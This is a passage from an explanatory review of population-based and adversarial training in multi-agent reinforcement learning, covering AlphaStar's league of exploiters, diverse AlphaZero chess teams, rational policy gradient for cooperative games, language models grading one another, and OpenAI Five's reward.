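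To train AlphaStar, DeepMind added opponents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands one of three "races" with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of 12 learning agents. The league regularly added frozen copies of these agents as further opponents.

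| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents and their saved copies | Each time it saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | One time in four when it saves a copy |

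Main agents chose each saved opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. If p = 1 and an agent beats three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, it plays them in 0%, 17% and 83% of these games. An exploiter could expose a weakness with a strategy that beat only the current main agent, so it didn't have to be a good all-round player.

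Imitating human games put AlphaStar above 84% of rated human players before league training began. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players, and its main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated humans.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the choice of opponents in a smaller set-up, with one map and one race. These runs used only main agents.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
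|---|---|---|
| Itself only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half itself, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past versions of the agent to self-play barely changed its rating but greatly reduced forgetting. Dropping self-play altogether made the agent much weaker, partly because it spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time.

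Adding exploiters brought a larger gain in strength. Main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of the whole league's performance when it plays its best mixture of agents rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

This is the best controlled evidence for leagues, but the test may have favoured them. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had practised against exploiters were better prepared. The larger leagues may also have used more computation in total, because exploiters need training too. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise for that agent, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

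Training on human games made an even bigger difference. In the same small set-up, an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games, and its main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a human player's opening plan. Much of the league's variety therefore came from people, and plain self-play might never have produced it.

*Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed results among 888 agents from the final league and found that specialised exploiters formed their own cluster. The exploiters also became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters had too little time to train. A main exploiter restarted once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps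 if it had not.

AlphaStar's ranked games did not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. The full league was also a single run, and no plain self-play program was trained at the same scale for comparison.

### Chess players with different objectives

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero players with different objectives. The players shared one network, which received a label identifying the player choosing the move. Player 0 earned reward only for the result of the game. Each of the others also earned a bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate. The bonus disappeared once their placements differed enough, so that the players would concentrate on winning.

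The players came to prefer different openings and castled at different times. The control was an ordinary AlphaZero program trained on the same number of games. Player 0 scored 54.25% against it, an advantage of about 30 Elo points, even though the team had divided its games among ten players. Choosing the best team member for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, an advantage of about 50 Elo points.

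The second figure is harder to interpret. Zahavy and colleagues chose each player by its results in hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent, and the ordinary program did not benefit from this selection. The match also compared only one training run of each kind.

More elaborate ways of choosing opponents within the team worked no better than simple ones. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this is because chess is largely transitive. The useful variety in this experiment therefore probably came from the players' objectives.

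The team also solved more puzzles than player 0 in most tests, with gains of up to 11 percentage points in a smaller version of the experiment. Often a player on the team had the right answer, but the selection rule did not choose that player. To guard against maximisation bias, Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a rule that takes the players whose value estimates are close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

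A separate experiment changed the starting positions. Ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of blocked positions designed to confuse computers. When it could start training games from those positions, without being told the solutions, it solved 96.23%. It solved 88.24% of positions held out at random from the same set, but only 11.76% when it trained on one well-known type and was tested on another. As with KataGo's seeded positions, the training corrected errors on similar cases but generalised poorly to different ones.

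### Finding weaknesses in cooperative games

An opponent trained to make the learner fail is useful in a zero-sum game, but in a cooperative game, a partner trained the same way can succeed simply by not helping. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

Suppose a learner chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both earn 1 if the choices are A and C, or B and D. Both lose 1 whenever the partner chooses E, and they earn 0 for any other combination. A partner rewarded for the learner's failure always chooses E, which teaches the learner nothing because A and B both lose 1.

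Lauffer and colleagues require the hostile partner's policy to be the best reply to at least one way the learner could play. This rules out E. If the learner always chooses A, the partner can still choose D, because D is the best reply to B. The learner can respond by playing B more often. If it plays A and B equally often, it earns an average of 0.5 against either C or D.

Their method, *rational policy gradient*, enforces this rule with an extra agent called a *manipulator*. The partner, which provides the variety in training, learns to earn as much of the game's real reward as possible when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator has the hostile objective. It adjusts its play so that the partner learns a policy that will expose the original learner's weaknesses. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In several cooperative games, this approach avoided sabotage and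 outperformed existing methods.

### Language models that evaluate one another

A population of language models can also provide different evaluators if each model grades the others' answers. Suppose each of three models gives an extra point to answers in its own style, and all three give an extra point to long answers. A model that grades its own long answer overrates it by two points. If the other two grade it instead, they don't reward its style, but they still overrate it by one point for its length.

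So the number of models matters less than how differently they err. The difference Carro and colleagues found between mixed panels and copies of one model also suggests this, but those judges were not learning from one another, so the result can't show whether the benefit would persist during training.

Models trained to please the same judges could easily become more alike, as the copies in RLER perhaps did. Chen and colleagues list *diversity collapse* among the typical failures of self-improving systems. They also rank sources of feedback, from formal verifiers (the strongest) to a model's own assessment (the weakest), and find that demonstrated gains follow this ranking. A varied panel of judges may be better than one judge, but it still provides only opinions unless some of its members can check the answer.

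### Which errors variety can correct

The methods differ in what they vary and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | What varied | What the players shared | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Past opponents and game conditions | Reward and network design | None in the public matches |
| AlphaStar's league | Opponents and human opening plans | Game result, network design and human starting data | Small-scale runs only |
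| Diverse chess team | Objectives | Game result and network | Ordinary AlphaZero with the same number of games |
| Rational policy gradient | Partners and manipulators' objectives | The game's reward | Existing training methods |
| Language models grading one another | Evaluators | Any preferences common to the models | Panels of untrained judges |

In the controlled comparisons, playing against past versions reduced forgetting in StarCraft, exploiters made the main agents stronger, and different objectives produced a somewhat better chess player. The successes of OpenAI Five and the full AlphaStar league show that these methods are compatible with very strong play, but not that plain self-play would have failed with the same computation.

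These methods cannot reveal a weakness that no member of the population can exploit. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new attackers after nine rounds of attack and defence, and Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of the main gaps.

A wrong final score can also make the oracle method reject an opponent it needs, just as a faulty evaluator removes the scissors player. If the scoring recorded D's result against A as −0.6 instead of +0.6, D would appear to average −0.28 against the old mixture, and there would be no reason to keep it.

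OpenAI Five is a small, real example of training with a flawed reward. Its agents earned points for gathering resources and other intermediate achievements as well as for winning. While repairing a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's roughly 159 million parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%. Berner and colleagues believe that training had not produced this improvement because the change left the total reward almost the same. More varied opponents would not necessarily have helped, since the agents would still have learned from the same reward.
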